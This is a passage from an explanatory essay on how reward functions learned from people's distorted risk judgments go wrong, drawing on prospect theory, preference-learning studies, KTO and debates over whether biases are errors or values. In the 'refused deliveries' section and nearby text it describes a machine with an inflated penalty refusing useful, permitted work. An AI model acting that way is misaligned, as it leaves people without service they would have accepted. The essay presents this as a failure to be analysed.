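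Neither source shows whether the people who say they are cautious are the same ones who click through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the rules people set with their own later decisions. In a simulated day, 35 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent that handled their email, travel and other tasks. They first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

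During the day, the agent attempted seven actions that went beyond its assigned task, such as reading recent bank transactions. When a participant's rule was "ask", they approved these actions 67 per cent of the time. A second group, who set no rules and decided on every action individually, approved them 40 per cent of the time.

Choosing "ask" mostly postpones the decision, so a designer shouldn't take it as a sign of a high penalty. A person who chooses it can then approve every request without breaking any rule. It is also unclear why the people who set rules approved more. They saw only the requests that their own rules sent them, and nothing real was at stake for either group.

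Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted the agent to handle particular actions. In the group that decided on everything individually, the outcomes still matched those preferences about 75 per cent of the time.

### What statements and behaviour leave out

Someone who states a crash limit in a questionnaire doesn't have to travel more slowly or pay a higher fare because of it. Her limit may be stricter than the one she would accept once the car started driving more cautiously in traffic. The budget d would then be too small for her real preferences.

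Behaviour has real costs, but it reflects more than preferences. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that risky driving depends partly on owning a car, and that some frequent risk-taking reflects addiction. A courier may speed because the schedule leaves no choice, and a family may drive an old car because they can't afford a safer one. People may also misjudge the risk they are taking. Suppose a driver is just willing to accept what she believes is a probability p′ of a crash in return for a benefit b. Her real penalty is b/p′. If the true probability is p, a designer who assumes she knows it will infer

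b/p = (real penalty) × p′/p.

A driver who underestimates the risk fourfold will therefore seem to mind crashes a quarter as much as she does.

Two imaginary drivers, Ana and Beth, show how this can mislead a designer. Both follow the car in front closely, which saves 30 seconds per trip but raises the crash rate from 1 to 5 in 100,000 trips. Because they accept 4 extra crashes per 100,000 trips to save 30 seconds each time, a designer would infer a penalty of at most 30/0.00004 = 750,000 seconds of travel time per crash. On a questionnaire, both say that a self-driving car should crash on no more than 1 in 100,000 trips.

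Ana's real penalty for a crash is 2,000,000 seconds. She follows closely because she thinks it adds only 1 crash per 100,000 trips, an expected penalty of 20 seconds per trip. The true expected penalty is 80 seconds, so by her own values she should keep a longer gap. A car using the penalty from her questionnaire would keep that gap, but one using the penalty inferred from her driving would follow too closely, as she does.

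Beth knows the true crash rates, and her real penalty for a crash is 500,000 seconds. Following closely saves her 30 seconds against an expected loss of 20, so the risk is worth taking. She named a strict limit only because she gave up nothing by writing it down. A car that copied her driving would suit her better than one that followed her questionnaire, which would waste her time.

Ana and Beth give the same answer and drive the same way, so the designer cannot tell from these data which of them needs the longer gap. To find out, the designer would also have to ask each of them how many extra crashes she thinks close following causes.

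## What happens to a reward function learned from distorted answers?

When people overweight a rare harm, a learning algorithm that assumes expected utility tends to make the penalty for that harm too large, because a larger penalty best fits their cautious answers. More answers of the same kind don't correct the error. With this penalty, the machine refuses useful work. If people underweight the harm instead, the machine causes more of it than they would accept.

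### How an algorithm learns from choices

A designer can convert a single answer into k by hand. Learning systems instead fit a reward function to hundreds or thousands of choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If V(A) and V(B) are the values of two options to a person, the model gives the probability that she picks A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(A) − V(B)))).

When the two options have equal value, she picks each half the time, and she picks the better one more reliably as the gap widens. The number β measures how consistent she is. In this model, her mistakes are random.

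The algorithm calculates how probable the recorded choices would be under a trial set of reward weights, then adjusts the weights to make those choices as probable as possible. Developers of language models use the same method in reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues explain in *KTO* (2024). There, A and B are two responses to the same request.

For risky options, the algorithm also needs a rule for calculating V, usually expected utility. For the self-driving car, staying parked is again worth 0, and driving is worth (1 − p) − pk, where p is the probability of a crash. With β set to 1 for simplicity, this value is also the log odds that a person sends the car out.

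Suppose p is 1 per cent and a person sends the car out in 40 per cent of her answers. The log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, so the algorithm solves 0.99 − 0.01k = −0.4 and gets a k of about 139.

Her true k is only 20. She weights probabilities by Prelec's curve with γ = 0.65, so a 1 per cent chance of a crash has a weight of 0.067. Driving is therefore worth 0.951 − 20 × 0.067 to her, also about −0.4. The crash appears in the algorithm's formula only as p × k, and the designer has fixed p at 0.01, so the algorithm can match her caution only by raising k.

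### Two explanations for the same answers

A person with a k of 139 who takes probabilities at face value would give the same answers at 1 per cent. A researcher could tell the two people apart by asking questions at other probabilities, but not by asking more at 1 per cent.

| Chance of a crash | How often a person with k = 139 and accurate weighting sends the car out | How often a person with k = 20 and γ = 0.65 does | Penalty inferred from the second person's answers |
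|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 6% | 37 |
| 1% | 40% | 40% | 139 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 60% | 607 |

The 10 per cent question distinguishes them best. In 50 such questions, the person who overweights would send the car out about three times, and the other almost certainly never would. Questions in which the harm is certain would also help, because all of these curves give a probability of 1 a weight of 1.

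If the designer asks equally often at all three probabilities, an algorithm that assumes expected utility estimates k at about 43 for the second person. It then predicts that she would send the car out 64 per cent of the time at a 1 per cent risk, when she actually does so 40 per cent of the time. The learned penalty therefore depends partly on which probabilities the designer asked about. The algorithm also predicts too little driving at 10 per cent and too much at the two lower risks, a pattern the designer could notice by checking predictions separately at each probability.

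The designer can't separate the penalty k from loss aversion by varying the probability. If staying parked is the reference point, the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies k at every probability, so the designer can learn only the product λ × k from the answers. To separate them, the designer would need one question in which an outcome counts as a loss and another in which the same outcome counts as a forgone gain.

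Related theory supports asking questions in varied conditions. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, show that behaviour only partly identifies a person's attitude to risk, and that observing the person in several environments reduces this problem. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) starts from a finite list of possible risk attitudes. To tell any two apart, a designer looks for a situation, much like the 10 per cent question above, in which they lead to different choices.

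Both approaches assume that the designer knows roughly what form the person's decisions take. Without this assumption, more environments don't help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not uniquely determine what a person wants and how they decide. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some explanations about as simple as the true one would lead a machine to act very badly. For example, the second person in the table could weight probabilities accurately but dislike exposure to any risk. To rule this out, the designer has to assume something about which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

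### Robots among simulated pedestrians

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* tests this confusion most directly. Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces. In each scene, the robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down, stopping or going forward and left. Pedestrians don't always react the same way, so the researchers simulated each action 50 times to get a distribution of outcomes.

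They described each outcome by five features and gave each feature a true weight in the reward:

| Feature | True weight |
|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| How far pedestrians had to deviate | −0.20 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Three artificial users then compared pairs of actions. The first followed expected utility. The second followed prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, including a λ of 2.25, and the third had stronger distortions, with a λ of 3. The researchers trained two kinds of learner on these comparisons, both using the Bradley-Terry model. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the reward weights. The other assumed prospect theory and estimated the weights and distortions together.

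The researchers tested the learners in scenes they had not seen and measured regret, which is how much worse the learner's chosen action was than the user's own choice. The prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, and it was much lower than the expected-utility learner's with both prospect-theory users.

When the user followed expected utility, however, the simpler learner did better. The prospect-theory learner used the data less efficiently because it had to estimate extra numbers it didn't need. Modeling bias when people aren't biased therefore reduces accuracy, at least with limited data.

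The experiment had no human subjects, so it shows what happens if people follow prospect theory but doesn't test whether they do. It also favoured the prospect-theory learner, which assumed the same kind of model that had generated the answers. The paper reports regret but not the learned weights, so it doesn't show directly how much the simpler learner inflated the collision penalty. Tung and colleagues suggest that distorted weights explain the higher regret, and the arithmetic for the car makes this plausible.

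The collision probabilities were also fairly high. With 50 runs per action, the rarest collision in the data has a probability of 2 per cent. At that probability, the second user gives a loss nearly four times its proper weight. The results may not carry over to much rarer harms.

### Learning risk attitudes from driving

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from people's actions instead of their answers, but the same confusion arises, as Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) show in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. In their model, a driver's actions depend only on the products of the cost weights of outcome features and the probabilities that the driver attaches to events. One of their methods estimates these products first, then approximately separates the weights from the probabilities, using the fact that the probabilities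 must add up to 1 and scaling the weights to do the same.

The researchers modelled a cautious driver as someone who considers a range of probabilities and plans for the worst of them. To test the model, they asked ten people in a driving simulator to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front randomly carried on, accelerated or braked (30 per cent probability each) or changed lanes (10 per cent). Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute.

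One very cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind on average. The fitted model suggests that this person treated the 30 per cent chance of braking as if it were between 50 and 85 per cent. The model predicted the driver's distance from the car in front about 22 per cent more accurately than a standard model that assumed accurate probabilities. The two models were about equally accurate for a driver who showed no such distortion.

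Distorted probabilities don't always inflate a learned penalty. As expected, the standard model put a higher weight on getting dangerously close to the car in front for another cautious driver, at 0.19 compared with 0.07 in the risk-sensitive model. But for the driver who stayed six car lengths behind, the standard model's weight was lower, at 0.05 compared with 0.09. An algorithm with six cost terms to adjust can attribute caution to the wrong term or fail to explain it. A designer therefore can't correct a learned penalty just by dividing it by a standard factor.

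These drivers may also have misjudged how often the car braked, since they had to learn the frequencies from experience. The fitted probabilities combine what a driver believed with how much weight the driver gave that belief.

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) use prospect theory more directly. Their algorithm estimates a person's reference point, loss aversion and sensitivity to gains and losses from behaviour. They demonstrated it on a simple grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers who respond to changing prices. They built the passenger model with a company's real prices and travel times.

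### When a known distortion helps

If the designer knows how someone distorts probabilities, the distortion can make her choices more informative. Suppose the car has a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing. A person who weights probabilities accurately would send it out 72.7 per cent of the time if her penalty k were 20 and 72.3 per cent if it were 40. The risk is too small to affect her choices much, so even thousands of answers would hardly be enough to tell the two penalties apart. A person who overweights the risk with γ = 0.65 would send the car out 60 per cent of the time with a k of 20 but only 45 per cent with a k of 40. Given her γ, an algorithm could work out which penalty she had from far fewer answers.

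In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found a similar advantage for many other biases. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, then measured how well an algorithm could infer each person's reward when it knew the bias. Seven of the eight kinds led to better inferences, at some strength, than perfectly rational behaviour. In one example, rational drivers merge into a gap between two cars whether or not they care about speed. Short-sighted drivers merge if they care little about speed but swerve around the car in front if they care a lot, so their behaviour shows how much they care.

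The one exception was a bias based on prospect theory. This is less discouraging than it seems, because the simulated bias changed only the values of gains and losses, not the probabilities. Another simulated bias, which made people treat rare outcomes as almost as likely as common ones, was among the most informative. That distortion is much stronger than the one prospect theory describes, but both give rare events too much weight.

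The benefit disappears when the algorithm has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues also ran the standard algorithm, which treats people as rational apart from random mistakes, on the simulated irrational people. It sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, though, assuming the right kind of bias was enough, even if the assumed strength was wrong. The study used only simulated people because researchers can't check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward without already knowing the true reward.

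How accurate the model of the person has to be is still uncertain. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved that a small bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward in specially constructed cases. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold, a rough estimate of γ would still be useful.

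### Prospect theory inside the training objective

The methods above use prospect theory to explain people's answers. Designers can also build it into the objective the machine optimises, which raises the question of whether they are modelling people or copying the distortions in their answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) train an agent to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. They copy human distortions into the agent's objective by having it minimise a cost that includes prospect theory's distorted values and probabilities. They say they want the agent to behave as a human user would in its place.

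The difference matters even when two machines start from equally accurate models of the person whose true k is 20. If the car crashes on 1 trip in 100, a machine that learns her k and discards her probability weighting assigns driving a value of 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so it drives. A machine that keeps the weighting assigns driving a value of −0.4, so it does not drive.

A robot with an undistorted objective sometimes still needs the distorted model to predict what a person nearby will do. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) found in user studies that prospect theory predicted people's risky choices more accurately than models that treated people as rational or randomly mistaken. The better predictions made collaboration between people and robots safer and more efficient.

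KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is harder to classify. It trains a language model on responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. For each response, Ethayarajh and colleagues calculate r, the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to produce that response than the original model was. They compare r with a reference point z₀, which reflects how far the trained model has moved from the original overall. Apart from a scale factor, the value of a response is

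λ_D × σ(r − z₀) if it is desirable, and λ_U × σ(z₀ − r) if it is undesirable,

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training raises these values, so desirable responses become more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, like prospect theory's declining sensitivity to large gains and losses.

KTO contains little of the distortion that inflates a crash penalty. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting because people judging a response don't see the probabilities of all the responses a model could give. They also set λ_D and λ_U to 1 by default, which removes loss aversion. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, they generally got the best results by giving desirable responses 1 to 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones. They suggest that giving undesirable responses more weight may work better for tasks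 such as preventing toxic language. These weights are based on test performance rather than on measurements of how much people mind a bad response.

KTO works well. On one set of mathematics problems, a model trained with it scored 53.5 per cent, compared with 40.0 per cent for the same model trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method based on pairwise choices. But these scores don't show that KTO recovers people's values. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that two reward functions can predict the same pairwise choices and still imply different values under prospect theory. Also, because the curve is flat at its ends, training nearly ignores examples that the model finds very hard to learn. This helps if the labels are wrong, but it could also hide a rare and important failure.

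In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add the probability distortion that KTO leaves out. They argue that people overestimate how often a model produces extreme outputs, and that training should reflect this perception. Their method compares the trained model's probability for each word or word fragment with a reference model's, and limits the difference before using it in training. It also updates the reference model regularly.

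With these changes, models trained on a fixed set of responses matched models trained on fresh responses at following instructions, and one version trained more than six times faster. Updating the reference model produced most of the improvement, rather than the limits that represent distorted probabilities. The method also helped with mathematics, where a program can check the answers and nobody's perception of risk should matter. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because mathematical reasoning still uses human language. A simpler explanation is that the changes make training more efficient for reasons unrelated to psychology. The researchers acknowledge that distortions measured with gambles for money may not carry over to a model's outputs.

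*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* describes a safety method for robots that trains on pairwise preferences and on labels that mark behaviour as safe or unsafe. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) weight the two labels separately and compare this weighting to loss aversion. But the weights come from the number of examples of each kind and a setting the designer chooses. If the designer makes unsafe behaviour count for more, the machine becomes more cautious whether or not the people who supplied the labels were loss averse.

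Designers can also add caution about rare disasters without using prospect theory. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, point out that a limit on expected cost can miss rare catastrophes, so they compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. In the basic version, the trained model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of cost. Another version lets designers choose how much the worst outcomes count, so they set the extra caution openly instead of getting it as a by-product of biased answers.

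### From a wrong penalty to refused deliveries

A fleet of delivery robots shows how these errors affect behaviour. Suppose a city orders 100,000 deliveries a year:

| Route | Deliveries ordered | Collision risk per delivery | Collisions if the robots make them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 3 |
| Busy streets | 30,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 15 |
| Rush-hour crossings | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 50 |

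Suppose again that the residents' true k is 700 deliveries per collision and, for simplicity, that the parcel arrives even after a collision. A robot should then deliver whenever the risk of a collision is below 1/k, or 1 in 700, so it should use the quiet and busy streets and refuse the rush-hour crossings.

Suppose the company learns k from choices near the residents' indifference point, and the residents weight probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses. An algorithm that assumes expected utility would infer a k of about 13,200, though this figure is only an illustration because the curve is unreliable at such small probabilities. If the company instead learns from operators who underestimate the risk sevenfold, it would infer a k of 100. The company could also ask residents for a budget, and they might name 9 collisions a year because they haven't considered how many deliveries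 they would lose under a stricter limit.

| Objective | What the robots do | Deliveries | Collisions | Net value to residents, in deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True penalty, k = 700 | Use quiet and busy streets | 90,000 | 18 | 77,400 |
| Inflated penalty, k = 13,200 | Use only quiet streets | 60,000 | 3 | 57,900 |
| Budget of 9 collisions | Use quiet streets and make 40% of busy-street deliveries | 72,000 | 9 | 65,700 |
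| Understated penalty, k = 100 | Use every route | 100,000 | 68 | 52,400 |

The last column subtracts 700 deliveries for each collision. By the residents' own standard, the inflated penalty loses the equivalent of 19,500 deliveries a year. The understated penalty loses the equivalent of 25,000 and causes 50 more collisions than they would accept.

Small errors in k would do no damage in this city. Any value between 200 and 2,000 leads to the same routes, because no route has a risk between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. Robots that can also adjust their speed, following distance and waiting time have many more options, so smaller errors would affect what they do.

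The company would probably notice the inflated penalty first. The robots would refuse every order on busy streets, about 80 a day, and customers would complain. With the understated penalty, deliveries would look better than they should, and collisions would rise from about one every three weeks to slightly more than one a week. In the first week, the company would have about a one in four chance of seeing no collision.

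## Are these distortions errors, or part of what people value?

Some of these distortions are errors, some reflect what people value, and a few are a mixture. The effects of wording and question format are the most plausible errors, and concern about who consents to a risk and who bears it is the most plausible value. Researchers still disagree about whether overweighting small probabilities and dreading catastrophes are errors or values.

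A designer has to decide whether a distortion is an error before correcting it. The delivery example assumed that the residents' true penalty was 700 deliveries per collision, but a real company would see only the answers that imply 13,200. If it cut the penalty to 700, its robots would make 30,000 more deliveries a year and cause 15 more collisions. That service would suit residents who had misjudged the small probabilities, but residents who meant their answers had tried to prevent those collisions.

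*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who overrules people's free choices needs strong evidence that the choices are mistaken. It therefore treats calling a sound choice a mistake as worse than missing a real one. That priority suits decisions that affect only the person choosing, but it suits robots less well because an uncorrected error can hurt people who never gave their preferences.

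### Telling errors from values

Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but perfect reasoning, would choose differently. People can misunderstand their options, or understand them and still fail to pick the one that best serves their aims. But the researchers doubt that evidence could ever prove the aims themselves wrong. For example, facts can show that someone is mistaken if she drinks sugary drinks because of false beliefs about the health risks, but not if she knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it.

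A designer can check for misunderstanding by asking people to write down what each option would lead to. Another test is to look for the same pattern in a task where it is certainly a mistake. The designer can also explain an inconsistency to people and see whether they keep their answers. If people still endorse their answers on reflection, there is a stronger case for treating those answers as values.

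Asking people how confident they feel about a choice is a poor test of whether it was an error. Bernheim and colleagues had participants rate possible reasons for their doubts about risky choices. For half of those choices, the highest-rated reason was that the option they had picked was risky. Reasons that suggested a poor decision, such as not understanding the options, were rated highest for only 22 per cent.

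### Do people stand by their inconsistent choices?

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried an informal version of the endorsement test on 11 students who had reversed their preferences between bets. Nine eventually changed an answer and two refused. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found modern expected utility theory, had a similar experience with a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, much like the one that tripped up the money managers. Savage's first answers violated his own theory, and he then concluded that they were an error. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine his reasoning. Allais did not think such answers were errors. According to Mongin's *The Allais paradox* (2019), Allais meant the problem as an argument about what a rational person may prefer, as well as a description of real people.

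In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in an experiment with real money. They explained six rules of rational choice, including transitivity and independence. Under transitivity, a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Under independence, a person who prefers A to B should still prefer A when the same chance of a third prize is mixed into both. The money managers violated independence, as does anyone who weights probabilities unevenly.

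Participants could let a rule make a later choice for them or keep that choice for themselves. They accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for deliberately absurd opposites of the rules. When they later chose between gambles, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. Participants then saw where their chosen gambles conflicted with the rules they had accepted. They changed their gambles in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

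These averages combine very different results for different rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to test whether people corrected violations of a sensible rule more often than violations of its absurd opposite. People did so for transitivity and for the rule that removing an option nobody chose should not change the choice. There was no such difference for independence, the rule that matters most for probability weighting. Bayle and colleagues also cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's argument for it.

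That doesn't prove that people endorse their violations, because they may not have recognised them. Bayle and colleagues suggest that violations of the more complex rules are harder to spot. In other cases people have a reason for the violation. A pair of gambles from *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. A single random draw decides which column pays out.

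| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Gambles A and B both offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but A offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and B only 38 per cent. A is therefore better under expected utility. But in one outcome, someone who picked A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42 per cent of people chose B, perhaps to avoid that regret.

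Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design by dropping the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better, and by letting everyone revise every choice. They tested four rules, not including independence. Of the violations they could clearly classify, nearly 70 per cent were intentional, meaning that participants kept their choices and rejected the rule. When people in Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) reconsidered choices about investing for retirement, their answers moved closer to all but one of the rules of expected utility, and the exception was related to regret.

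The share of answers that count as "mistakes" depends heavily on which rule researchers test and how they present it. People who revise an answer may be deferring to an expert, or forming a new preference rather than uncovering an old one. A designer who treats revisions as evidence of mistakes should give people the best reason for each answer and let them leave a conflict unresolved.

### Is probability weighting a mistake about complexity?

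*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) looked for probability weighting in valuations that involved no probabilities. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay its contents. In the riskless version, called a mirror, it would pay the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which is exactly $2.50 in this example. Valuing this mirror at any other amount is a mistake, however much someone likes or dislikes risk.

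Participants made much the same errors whether a set of boxes paid the amount in one box drawn at random (a lottery) or the average of all the boxes (a mirror). They overvalued sets with a few $25 boxes and undervalued sets with many, and did the reverse for losses. Across eight such tasks, the pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong in mirrors. People who showed the patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). Oprea concludes that the patterns come largely from shortcuts people take when something is hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat them as preferences.

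In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attribute Oprea's results to a confusing experiment instead. In Oprea's data, 75 per cent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25 per cent, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. In a post on the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21 per cent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more than a 90 per cent chance of $25, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

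Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Someone who picks a value at random from a list running from $0 to $25 will usually overvalue a prospect worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50. If the same people are careless with both mirrors and lotteries, their errors in the two tasks will also be correlated.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average mirror value still deviated in the direction of prospect theory in every task, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong. Oprea also says that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, who had to correct each error before moving on, and error rates fell by more than half along the way. People who made more errors also showed stronger patterns in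 lotteries, and confusing a mirror with a lottery can't explain that. *Reply to Data Colada* adds that the mirrors were meant to measure careless shortcuts.

Oprea's evidence shows that people can produce these patterns by mistake, at least when they value prospects from a list, but not how much of the pattern in ordinary gambles comes from mistakes. The critics' evidence shows that most people who understood the task treated risk differently from arithmetic, but a pattern that appears only under risk could still be a mistake about risk.

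In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but rejects the inference drawn from it. Oprea uses "preference" for what is truly good for a person, while most economists use it for whatever a person chooses. In the usual sense, people do have preferences that weight probabilities unevenly, and complexity helps to explain why. Kahneman and Tversky never called such preferences rational, and wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker thinks that Oprea's mirrors support probability weighting as a description of behaviour and show more clearly than before that it is irrational.

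Bernheim and colleagues ran the largest test, with over 4,000 participants. People chose between a sure payment and an alternative, which was either a gamble or a riskless payment they had to calculate. Someone who always took the larger payment, or the larger expected payment, would pick the sure payment half the time.

| Condition | Picked the sure payment over a gamble | Picked it over a riskless calculation |
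|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 76% | 64% |
| First wrote down what each ticket would pay | 74% | 55% |
| Format like Oprea's, with reminders that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Format like Oprea's, no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

As people came to understand that the riskless task had no risk, their apparent caution in that task nearly disappeared, but they remained cautious about real gambles. The same happened with the common ratio effect, which probability weighting predicts: people take more risk when the chances of both prizes shrink by the same factor. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the effect was 16 percentage points for gambles and zero for riskless payments.

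The findings of Bernheim and colleagues are strong evidence against treating mirrors as proof that caution is a mistake. But they did not test gambles with losses, where overweighting a small probability inflates a crash penalty. They also don't claim to have shown that people's choices under risk are sound.

Repeated decisions give a separate reason to treat the weighting as an error in a machine's objective. On Prelec's curve with γ = 0.65, a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash gets a weight of 0.030, so the weights for ten such trips add up to 0.30 when a person considers each trip separately. If she considers the ten trips together, the chance of a crash is about 1 per cent, which gets a weight of 0.067. Her implied penalty would change more than fourfold depending on how the designer grouped the trips, although the crashes would be just as bad.

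### Dread and the price of a catastrophe

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a possible outcome stirs strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Governments that act on these feelings may spend money on rare, frightening hazards when it could save more lives elsewhere. Paul Slovic and others reply that lay people have a richer idea of risk than a count of deaths. They think lay people reasonably care whether those exposed have consented, whether they have any control, whether the risk is fairly shared, and whether many could die at once.

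Suppose a city is choosing software for its robotaxis. If each car runs separately, there is a 1 in 10 chance each year of a crash that kills one person. If a central computer runs them all, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 100. Both systems have 0.1 expected deaths a year. A resident prefers separate cars and would accept up to 0.3 expected deaths a year from them to avoid the central computer. She treats a death in the catastrophe as three times as bad as a death in an ordinary crash.

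To test for neglect of probability, the city could ask her again after engineers cut the chance of a central failure to 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. If she weights deaths in a catastrophe three times as heavily as other deaths, her limit for separate cars should fall to 0.03. If she still says 0.3, she would accept 30 expected deaths from separate cars to avoid one from a central failure. Neither consent nor the size of the disaster has changed, so Slovic's reasons can't explain her answer. But she may not believe the engineers, since nobody can check a 1 in 10,000 figure against a few years of driving. The city should ask what chance she thinks is right before concluding that she neglects probability.

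The city could test for values by keeping the probabilities fixed and changing who is exposed. If her factor of three disappears when the 100 people are passengers who knew and accepted the risk, she cares about consent. If it grows when they all live in one poor district that the taxis don't serve, she cares about fairness. A disaster that kills 100 people at once may also overwhelm hospitals or destroy a neighbourhood, and counting these further harms is not a mistake about the number of deaths.

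Sunstein's objection still matters if her preference is sincere. At the limit she set, the city would accept two extra deaths every ten years to avoid the central system, and the people who die may not share her view. She should see that figure before she answers. If she understands it and keeps her answer, the city has no factual basis for calling her answer an error, but it must still decide whether her values should outweigh other people's lives.

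No one knows whether these distortions are more often errors or part of what people value. The experiments that had people reflect on their choices used gambles for money, so they don't show how many people would keep their extra demands after seeing how many lives would be lost as a result. The evidence that emotion dulls people's sense of probability is weak, but some dread is based on false beliefs about death tolls.

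### Is there a true number to recover?

Separating errors from values may wrongly assume that people have a preference before they are asked for it. Slovic, Lichtenstein and others concluded from preference reversals that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question supplies. A resident may never have thought about how many deliveries a collision is worth. If so, a designer who tries to remove the bias from her answer may have no earlier preference to recover.

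Oprea's data support this view. Having participants name a price instead of choosing from a list changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. The low agreement between different measures of risk preference is also consistent with this view.

Other results suggest that people don't invent their risk preferences entirely on the spot. Frey and colleagues measured people's general attitude to risk and found it fairly stable over six months. In five versions of Bernheim and colleagues' task, the overall share choosing a sure payment over a gamble stayed between 74 and 78 per cent. But all five versions offered a choice between two options, so the result doesn't show that preferences are stable across different ways of asking.

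People may also have firm limits without having an exact number. A resident could waver between penalties of 700 and 1,400 but reject both 10 and a million. In the delivery city, any penalty between 200 and 2,000 leads to the same routes, so the company would not need her exact number. It would need one only if the range she was unsure about included a penalty at which the robots' behaviour changed.

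### A verdict on each distortion

| Distortion | Stronger claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats and arbitrary wording | Error | The answer changes although the risk does not |
| Anchors, list length and insensitivity to range | Error | The form changes the penalty, not the person's aims |
| Reversals between choosing and pricing | Error in at least one answer | Both answers can't guide the same machine, though the conflict doesn't show which is wrong |
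| Ignoring a risk because it is tiny or has not happened yet | Error | The person acts as if the chance were zero |
| Overweighting a stated small risk | Probably an error for repeated decisions, disputed for single ones | The penalty depends on how the designer groups the trips |
| Loss aversion | Mixed | The reference point may be arbitrary or may matter morally |
| Dread that rests on false beliefs or neglect of probability | Error | Correct figures, or a change in the probability, can expose it |
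| Concern for consent, control and fairness | Value | It concerns real differences between risks with equal deaths |
| Extra weight on catastrophes | Value, if people keep it after seeing the cost in lives | No fact about the risk refutes it |

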